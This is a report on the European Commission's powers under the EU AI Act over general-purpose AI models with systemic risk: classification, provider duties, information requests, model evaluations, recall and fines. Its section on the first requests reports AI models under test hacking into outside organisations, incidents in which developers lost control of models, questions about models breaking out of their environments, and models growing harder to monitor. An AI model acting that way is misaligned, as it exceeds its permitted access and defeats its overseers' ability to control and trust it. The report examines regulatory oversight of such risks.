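# The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act

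## Which models do the Commission's powers cover, and what must their providers do?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Most of its rules cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which are large trained networks that can do many kinds of work and that companies can build into many products.

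National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, written for the European Parliament's research service, calls this a "hybrid enforcement model". The Commission's enforcement powers over models apply from 2 August 2026, and it lists them in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can request information and access to a model for testing, require measures against risks, impose fines, and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

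Parliament and Council amended the Act shortly before that date through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Among other things, it postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change Articles 51 to 55 (the classification of models and the duties of their providers), Articles 88 to 94 (the Commission's powers) or Article 101 (fines). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with additions in green and deletions in red.

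### Model, provider, market

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream systems. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows several of the Article 3 definitions beside the article's text.

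Nobody can measure "significant generality" directly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative test. Training must have taken more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication), and the model must be able to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. A model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Because the test is only indicative, a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition, however much computation its training used. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has final authority over what the Act means.

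A provider is a person or body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether for money or free of charge. This applies wherever the provider is based, so a California developer that offers its model in the EU is included. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that modify or fine-tune someone else's model (train it further for their own purposes) become providers only in exceptional cases. The guidelines set the threshold for computation used in the modification at one third of that used to train the original model.

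A provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the Union. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. This includes paid access over the internet, free downloads and models inside the provider's own app. The Commission also counts internal use if the company runs the model in processes that are essential for a product or service it supplies to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

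### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

All providers of general-purpose AI models have some duties, but the heavier ones apply only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models"). Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises whenever the best models improve. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An earlier Commission question-and-answer document gives easier access to chemical or biological weapons as an example of such a risk.

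*Article 51* of the AI Act sets out two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as having systemic risk. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once the cumulative computation used to train the model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Classification in this first way does not require a Commission decision.

Engineers can estimate the figure before training ends with a rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × training tokens, which the guidelines also accept for the usual kind of language model. The six comes from the arithmetic. For each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction, then roughly twice that work to calculate how each parameter should change. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

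6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 3.6 times the threshold. A model trained on the same text would cross it at about 111 billion parameters. The rule covers one training run, but Article 51 counts cumulative computation, so later fine-tuning adds to the total.

Once a model meets the condition, its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks under *Article 52*. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an article by lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines as requiring an argument based on the model's capabilities.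 The best candidate is presumably a model that was trained with a great deal of computation but is much less capable than the leading models. Article 52 does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission considers the argument.

The second route is designation by the Commission. On its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel (independent experts who advise the AI Office), the Commission may decide that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the first group. It must apply the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the computation used for training, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and the number of users. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market if at least 10,000 registered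 business users in the Union have access to it. The Commission can also designate a model if it learns that the provider should have notified it of the model but did not.

The Commission can use designation to cover models that a measure of training computation would miss. For example, a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, giving it much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation under Annex XIII, but only after six months and with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

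The threshold is a fixed number, although the definition it serves changes as the most advanced models improve. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update to which the Commission had not committed itself. Many of those models will be far from the most advanced, but each provider will still have to notify the Commission and either accept the heavier duties or argue that its model should be exempt from them. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or Council objects within three months (either can extend the period by another three). According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026),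 an internal note listed the threshold review as a priority for the year and work on the systemic-risk criteria as something to set aside. The Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review" in its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still has 10²⁵.

### The duties

The duties are cumulative. Providers of free and open-source models have the fewest, provided that they publish the weights (the trained parameters) and information on the model's architecture and use. They lose this relief entirely if the model belongs to the systemic-risk class.

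| Duty | Article | General-purpose model | Free and open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, for the AI Office on request | 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
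| Representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | 52(1) | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation of the model, including adversarial testing | 55(1)(a) | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | 55(1)(b) | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | 55(1)(c) | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity of the model and its physical infrastructure | 55(1)(d) | No | No | Yes |

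Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation describing how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found. In principle, the AI Office can therefore learn a good deal by requesting a file that must already exist. The article also requires providers to cooperate with the Commission and the national authorities as necessary.

Article 54, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, in writing, before they place a model on the market. This gives the Commission a contact within the EU for these providers, which include most of the largest. The representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and answer the AI Office's reasoned requests. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

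In Article 55, adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave in order to find and reduce systemic risks. Providers must assess and mitigate these risks whether they come from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Neither article lists tests that a model must pass or sets a level of risk at which a provider must stop.

### What the Code of Practice changes

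Much of the missing detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security concerns only providers of systemic-risk models.

Signing the Code changes how a provider proves that it complies with the Act, but does not change its duties. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard requested by the Commission) is published. A provider that follows such a standard receives a presumption of conformity, which means the Commission starts from the assumption that the provider complies with whatever the standard covers. According to recital 41 of the Omnibus, codes of practice have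 "limited legal effect" and do not grant this presumption.

For that reason they also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code general validity within the Union. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved code of practice", and recital 41 cites Article 54(2), on the representative, where the legislators almost certainly meant Article 55(2). These drafting slips are unlikely to cause problems for signatories, since the recital also states that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate, and the Commission and the member states have confirmed that this one is adequate.

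A provider that does not sign the Code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. This is probably the larger difference in practice. The Commission wrote in its guidelines that, when supervising signatories, it would focus on whether they follow the Code, and that other providers should expect more requests for information and access to their models. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. Meta declined in July 2025, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025).

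### Who enforces the duties, and from when

Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V" (full text in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*). A French or Irish authority therefore cannot order a provider to produce a risk assessment under Article 55, or fine it for a poor one. The legislators gave the Commission these powers to make the best use of expertise at Union level (*Recital 162*). The Commission must entrust the work to the AI Office, but the two are legally one body because Article 3 treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

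A national authority can ask the Commission to act where that is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own tasks. Under Article 75(3), if the authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the AI model inside it, it can ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, any information it considers relevant.

The Omnibus enlarged the AI Office's role for AI systems, but this change did not alter the rules on models. The office now has exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both, and over systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The new Articles 75a to 75d provide powers over these systems, such as on-site inspections and daily penalty payments. When a company builds a chatbot on its own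 general-purpose model, the chatbot therefore falls under the AI Office as a system under Article 75, and the model does so under Articles 88 to 94, with different powers for each.

Article 113 sets the timetable, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the article's current text. Chapter V, with all the duties above, has applied since 2 August 2025. The chapter on penalties began to apply on the same day, except for Article 101, which lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models. That article and the powers in Articles 88 to 94 began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. For a year, providers had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce, and the AI Office used the time to hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. It still prefers such talks and keeps its formal powers for cases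 where they are not enough.

Article 111(3), which the Omnibus also left unchanged, gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to take the steps necessary to comply. The deadline depends on when each model was launched, so one company's models can have different deadlines. A model it launched in June 2025 has until August 2027, while a new one it launched in September 2025 had to comply from its first day on the market.

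## How can the Commission find out what a model can do?

The Act leaves most of the testing to the company that made the model, so the Commission starts from what that company has written about the model. Articles 89 to 92 give the Commission ways to learn more, from complaints to its own tests. The table's entries on requests and evaluations follow the current texts on the European Commission's *Article 91* and *Article 92* pages.

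| Power | Who can start it | Condition | What the document must state | What the provider must hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint (Article 89) | A company that builds AI systems on the model | It alleges a breach of the Act | The provider's contact point, the facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for alleging a breach | Nothing at this stage |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel | It has reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that the model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class | The provider's contact point, the facts and the reasons for the alert | Nothing at this stage |
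| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission, on its own initiative or at the panel's substantiated request | Information beyond the existing documentation must be necessary to assess compliance; a request made for the panel must be necessary and proportionate for its tasks | Legal basis, purpose, information required, deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers | The documentation under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information requested |
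| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office, after consulting the AI Board | Information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or systemic risks at Union level need investigating | For access to the model: legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline, and the fines for failing to give access | Access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code |

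The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states. The AI Office must consult it before an evaluation but does not need its consent.

### Monitoring, complaints and alerts

Article 89 allows the AI Office to take the "necessary actions" to monitor whether providers comply with the Act and follow codes of practice, but it does not list those actions. Presumably the office does not need its formal powers to read a provider's published reports or to try a publicly available model as any customer could.

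The same article gives companies that build on a model the right to complain. Article 53 entitles these companies to documentation about the model, so they are well placed to notice when it is missing or wrong. They see much less of the provider's internal testing, and some may hesitate to report a supplier they depend on. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for evaluations and for cases that may end in a fine. If a complaint leads to proceedings and the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, the regulation requires it to let the complainant comment before it adopts the decision closing the proceedings.

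The AI Office has also opened channels that go beyond this right. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists a general complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate reporting channel for companies that build on models. The whistleblower tool may prove the most useful, since a provider's employees can know about failed tests or incidents missing from the documentation.

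Under Article 90, the scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model or to one that belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission may then use its other powers to investigate, after informing the Board, but it does not have to. The panel does not have to rely on public information, because it can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026. They serve for two years in a personal capacity, and most work in academia (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

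The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and whether people can still monitor what models do. The Commission did not mention a qualified alert in its short account of the meeting.

### Requests for information

The Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require. It can ask for further information only if it needs it to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. For models with systemic risk, this rules out few questions about safety, because the provider has a broad duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It rules out more for other general-purpose models. For example, the Commission would struggle to justify detailed questions about such a model's hacking abilities unless it suspected that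 the model posed systemic risk.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it sends a request for information, but the provider has no right to one. Lawyers may answer on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete. Article 91 sets no standard deadline for answering. Under the Implementing Regulation, a provider that needs more time must ask before the deadline passes and give reasons. The Commission considers whether a delay would harm its investigation.

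The Commission can request information and use its other investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. A company that receives a request may therefore not be facing a case that could end in a fine for breaking the Act's substantive rules, but it can be fined for giving a misleading answer.

### Evaluations

The Commission can evaluate a model on two grounds. The first is to assess compliance, which applies to any general-purpose model, but the Commission must first have requested information under Article 91 and found it insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at Union level, which applies only to systemic-risk models. The Commission could test one of these models without first requesting information if it thought the risk serious enough. Article 92 mentions an alert from the scientific panel as a typical reason for such an evaluation but does not require one.

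Before asking for access, the AI Office may again hold a structured dialogue, this time about the provider's internal testing and safeguards. A provider that answers well might persuade the office that the test is unnecessary.

#### Access to the model

Article 92 names two forms of access: source code and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which a program can send a model input and receive its output. The Implementing Regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), goes a good deal further. The Commission can also demand:

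- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- internal access, up to and beyond every level that the provider grants its own employees;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is interacting with the model.

Each form of access lets an evaluator check different things. Through an ordinary API, an evaluator sees how the model behaves with the provider's safeguards in place. An evaluator who has the weights can train the model further to find out whether it still has abilities that safety training suppressed. Access to the infrastructure helps an evaluator check compliance with the cybersecurity duty in Article 55. The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so the Commission could hardly demand the weights to check a copyright policy.

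The Commission must specify the technical means, components, conditions and time limit in its decision. It may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before a response) and throughput (the amount of work the connection can handle). These details matter because an evaluator may need to run thousands of long tasks, and a provider could obstruct the work with a slow connection without refusing access. The regulation also forbids technical or other constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

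The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider might learn the test questions and train its next model on them. The regulation doesn't specify who pays for the computation, or whether "access to model weights" means receiving a copy or only working on the provider's servers. The form of access matters for security because each additional copy could be stolen. The Commission would presumably settle how the weights are accessed in the conditions of each decision.

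#### Experts and secrets

The Commission can evaluate a model with its own staff or appoint independent experts to do it. It can choose these experts through a public call for expressions of interest, from a standing list set up through such a call, or through the EU's procurement procedures. The quickest option is to appoint members of the scientific panel, which the Commission can do directly.

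When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider any earlier appointments as its evaluator, and any contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would have made it hard to find evaluators, because people who know how to test the most advanced models have often learned by working with the companies that make them.

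Providers can object in writing to an expert but have no veto. The Commission may end an appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also do so if new circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

Before appointing experts, the Commission must assess whether they have, or can use, suitable security protocols. The experts must declare their interests, keep what they see confidential and observe the professional secrecy that the EU treaties impose on officials. Under the Act's confidentiality rule, Article 78(2), they may ask only for strictly necessary data, and must protect it and delete it once they no longer need it.

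If the Commission opens proceedings that may lead to a fine, it generally must not disclose business secrets in the documents it collects. It can tell a company to mark each secret, justify the claim and supply a redacted version, and it may treat the material as not confidential if the company doesn't. If the Commission rejects a claim of secrecy or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it must give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can still order disclosure in a reasoned decision, but it must wait at least a week after notifying the company of that decision before disclosing the material.

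### The first requests

Before August 2026, the Commission relied on providers to cooperate voluntarily. The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, for months before the company agreed in June to share it. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had broken into the systems of outside organisations. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began to apply, its officials said they were in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters).

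The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. EU competition law distinguishes a simple request from a decision that makes an answer compulsory. A company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a simple request but not for ignoring it, though the Commission can follow up with a decision. Article 91 does not draw this distinction and states that the provider "shall supply" the information. The Commission still seems to be working in two steps. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it can send a second request if a company does not answer the first, and a company that ignores both risks a fine.

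The August requests covered two fairly separate subjects. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions about safety and security. The Commission wanted to know:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
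- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen did not say how many companies received these questions. She explained that some did not receive them because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The larger number in the reports, more than 30, is the number of companies that received questions about copyright. These developers had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

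Virkkunen did not name any recipients either, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Euractiv. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after the cyberattacks. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) five days later. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent formal requests because it found those documents insufficient. Virkkunen had meanwhile told the scientific panel that the first requests also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

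By November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report by the journalist Maximilian Henning, in which a Commission spokesperson said the questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question goes beyond the summer's incidents, and at present the companies may be the only ones able to answer it.

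The Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92. Its spokesperson said in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. If the Commission finds the information insufficient to judge compliance, it can use the first ground for an evaluation. It could have used the second ground, systemic risk, since August, but it began with written questions, which fits its stated preference for dialogue.

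### The means to check the answers

Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos, also provides support. A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. The two units' figures may reflect different dates or different ways of counting. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation.

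On either count, the safety unit is small for its task. According to Bertuzzi's April report, tens of models would pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within months. With 30 such models, the unit would have little more than one person for each, and its staff presumably also have to read risk reports, follow up incidents and answer providers' questions. The Commission will not need to test every model, and outside experts can do much of the work, but someone in the office still has to decide what to test, specify the access needed and judge whether the results show a breach.

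Without its own tests, the Commission relies heavily on what providers tell it. A provider calculates how much computation was used to train its model, which determines whether the model is presumed to belong in the systemic-risk class. The provider also runs the evaluations that Article 55 requires and describes the results. If the Commission requests more information, that comes from the provider too. The threat of a fine makes lying risky, but it does little about tests that the provider designed badly or never thought to run.

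An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, makes a similar argument. Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote it with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, for instance about computation and evaluation results, and to follow information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, stronger measures. The signatories are campaigning for strict enforcement, but the Act supports them on this point, because an evaluation under Article 92 is the only one of the four powers that lets the Commission test a provider's claims on the model itself.

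## Can the Commission take a model off the market, and what if the provider refuses?

If documents or tests reveal a problem, the Commission can use Article 93 to ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101. Neither article lets the Commission switch a model off itself. The European Commission's *Article 93* page shows that the article is only three short paragraphs long, and it leaves much that providers could dispute.

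### What the Commission can ask for

"Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) mitigate a systemic risk at Union level, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one;
- (c) restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

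Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission can therefore use point (a) to ask for a missing copyright policy, but not for a better risk assessment or stronger cybersecurity. Point (b), which the legislators may have expected to cover safety, does so only in part, because testing a model cannot show, for example, that its provider reported a serious incident too late. The most direct response to a breach like that is a fine.

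Point (b) requires an evaluation under Article 92, so even alarming written answers are not enough. In September, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission could base a request under point (b) on those results only if the tests were part of an Article 92 evaluation, and it has not announced one.

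### Is a recall a last resort?

Point (c) has no condition of its own beyond "necessary and appropriate". It can be read as a free-standing power, because the legislators attached a further condition to point (b) but not to point (c), and lawyers usually treat such a difference as deliberate. On this reading, the Commission could ask any provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it based on documents or an incident report, even if the model poses no systemic risk. This would be a little odd, because the Commission would need an evaluation to ask for a new safeguard but not to ask for the model's removal.

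The other reading treats the three points as steps. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the Commission's powers as "designed to escalate in sequence" and places restriction, withdrawal and recall at the extreme end. The law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) mentions them as an option "in serious cases". The legal argument for this reading rests on proportionality, a general principle of EU law that requires an authority to choose the least burdensome of several suitable measures. If a better filter would deal with the risk, withdrawing the model is not necessary.

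The two readings can largely be reconciled. Article 93 does not oblige the Commission to try points (a) and (b) first, but the Commission would have to explain why they would not be enough. Without an evaluation, that explanation would be hard to defend in court unless the danger was already clear, for instance because people had used the model in a serious attack and its safeguards had failed. Restriction is also much milder than recall. Cornelißen notes that a restriction might only mean that certain versions or functions of a model are unavailable in the EU.

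### What withdrawal and recall mean for a model

The European Commission's *Article 3* page has definitions of withdrawal and recall, but only for AI systems. Withdrawal means any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means any measure that aims to get a system back from the companies and bodies using it, to take it out of service or to disable it. The Act does not define restriction at all. Applied to models by analogy, the terms would mean roughly this:

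| Measure | Model on the provider's servers | Model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Limit who in the EU can use the model, or which functions they get | Offer the weights only to some users in the EU |
| Withdrawal | Stop offering the model to new customers in the EU | Remove the weights from download pages that serve the EU |
| Recall | Cut off existing customers in the EU | Ask everyone in the EU who has a copy to stop using it |

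All three are technically easy when the model runs on the provider's servers, because every user depends on those servers. Companies that have built products on the model might have little time to find another. Cornelißen cites the US restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June as an example of how quickly a model can become unavailable.

If thousands of people have already downloaded a model's weights, the provider could delete its own download page, notify the users it knows and ask other websites to remove their copies, but many copies would remain. The definition of recall covers measures "aiming to achieve" a result, so a provider that made a serious effort would probably have complied even if the recall largely failed. A request to the original developer would not bind another company that had modified the model and become a provider itself, so the Commission would have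 to send that company a separate request.

These measures also apply only to the EU market, so a company could withdraw a model in Europe and keep selling it in the United States. Withdrawal would protect European users from a model that gives dangerous medical advice, but it would do less against a model that is good at hacking, because an attacker elsewhere could still use it against a European hospital. Leaving the market is also different from ending development, and Article 93 does not mention training.

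### Does a request bind the provider?

For practical purposes, a provider has a legal duty to comply with a lawful request for measures under Article 93. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply, and the recital on fines, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, also treats this failure as an infringement. The wording of Article 93 might suggest that a provider is free to refuse, because it uses "request" for all three kinds of measure and "decision" only for commitments.

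The wording could still matter in court. Companies can ask the EU courts to annul an act of the Commission if it has binding legal effects, and they normally have two months to do so. A provider can therefore challenge a request at once if it is binding, but otherwise may have to refuse, wait for a fine and then argue that the measure was never necessary. The threat of a fine makes it more convincing that a request is binding, and a careful provider would challenge it within the two months.

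### Dialogue, commitments and the right to be heard

Before it requests a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. The provider of a model with systemic risk can use the dialogue to offer commitments. It might promise, for example, to delay a risky function or to let outside experts test each new version. The Commission can then make the commitments binding by decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action".

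Christoph compares this procedure with EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by changing its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law. Article 93 is narrower because it covers only commitments to mitigate a systemic risk at Union level. A provider cannot use it to settle a copyright case, and providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk cannot use it at all.

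The AI Act does not make clear whether the Commission can fine a provider for breaching its binding commitments. Competition law expressly allows such fines. Article 101 of the AI Act allows them only if a commitment that the provider itself offered counts as a measure "requested under Article 93". The Commission chose a different remedy in the Implementing Regulation, which lets it reopen closed proceedings if a provider does not respect its commitments, if the measures prove ineffective or if the systemic risks change significantly. It can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

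Providers also have a right to be heard before the Commission requests a measure. Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, applies Article 18 of the EU's general law on product safety checks, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), with the necessary changes. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company which legal remedies it has, and give it at least 10 working days to respond beforehand. In urgent cases the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

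### Can the Commission block a model urgently?

In March 2026 the Commission published a draft of the Implementing Regulation that went further than Article 93. PPC Land (2026) reported that the draft would have let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before opening proceedings. The Commission kept this power in Article 5(3) of the adopted text. To use it, the Commission must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act. The case must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

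Article 5(3) lets the Commission "order" a measure, while Article 93 only lets it request one. But Article 5(3) requires a likely breach of the law, so it would not cover a dangerous model whose provider has complied with the Act. It also applies only before proceedings open and sets no maximum duration for a measure.

A provider could challenge the legal basis of this power. Articles 88 to 94 do not mention interim measures, and Article 101(6) authorises the Commission only to adopt detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. A power to keep a product off the market before such proceedings begin does not obviously fit either description, and the Commission may not use an implementing act to add essential rules to a law. Its best answer is probably that Parliament and Council had already given it the substance of the power, because Article 93(1)(c)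 covers withdrawal and the rule borrowed through Article 94 allows urgent action without a prior hearing. That is reasonable, but it does not fully explain how a power to request withdrawal became a power to order it. The penalty for disobedience is also uncertain, because Article 101 does not mention interim measures.

### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets out four grounds for a fine. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

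- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- did not comply with a request for information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- did not comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- did not give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The first ground for fines covers breaches of Article 55, so the Commission can fine a provider for a poor risk assessment even though point (a) of Article 93 does not let it request a better one.

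The Commission may find it difficult to prove intent or negligence. In competition cases, as Orrick (2024) explains, it can enter a company's premises and seize documents, and it values early drafts because they may show what the company intended. But the AI Act gives it no direct power to inspect premises or interview staff when it investigates a model. Negligence is easier to show than intent, since a provider that received clear warnings and did nothing has probably been negligent whatever it intended.

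#### How large can a fine be?

The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

This is above €15 million, so the maximum is €600 million. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million:

3% × €200 million = €6 million

For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, which is 7.5% of its turnover. The €15 million and 3% limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the company, the larger the maximum is as a share of turnover. Article 101 doesn't set a lower maximum for start-ups, but the Commission must keep every fine proportionate. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments made under Article 93(3) or the Code.

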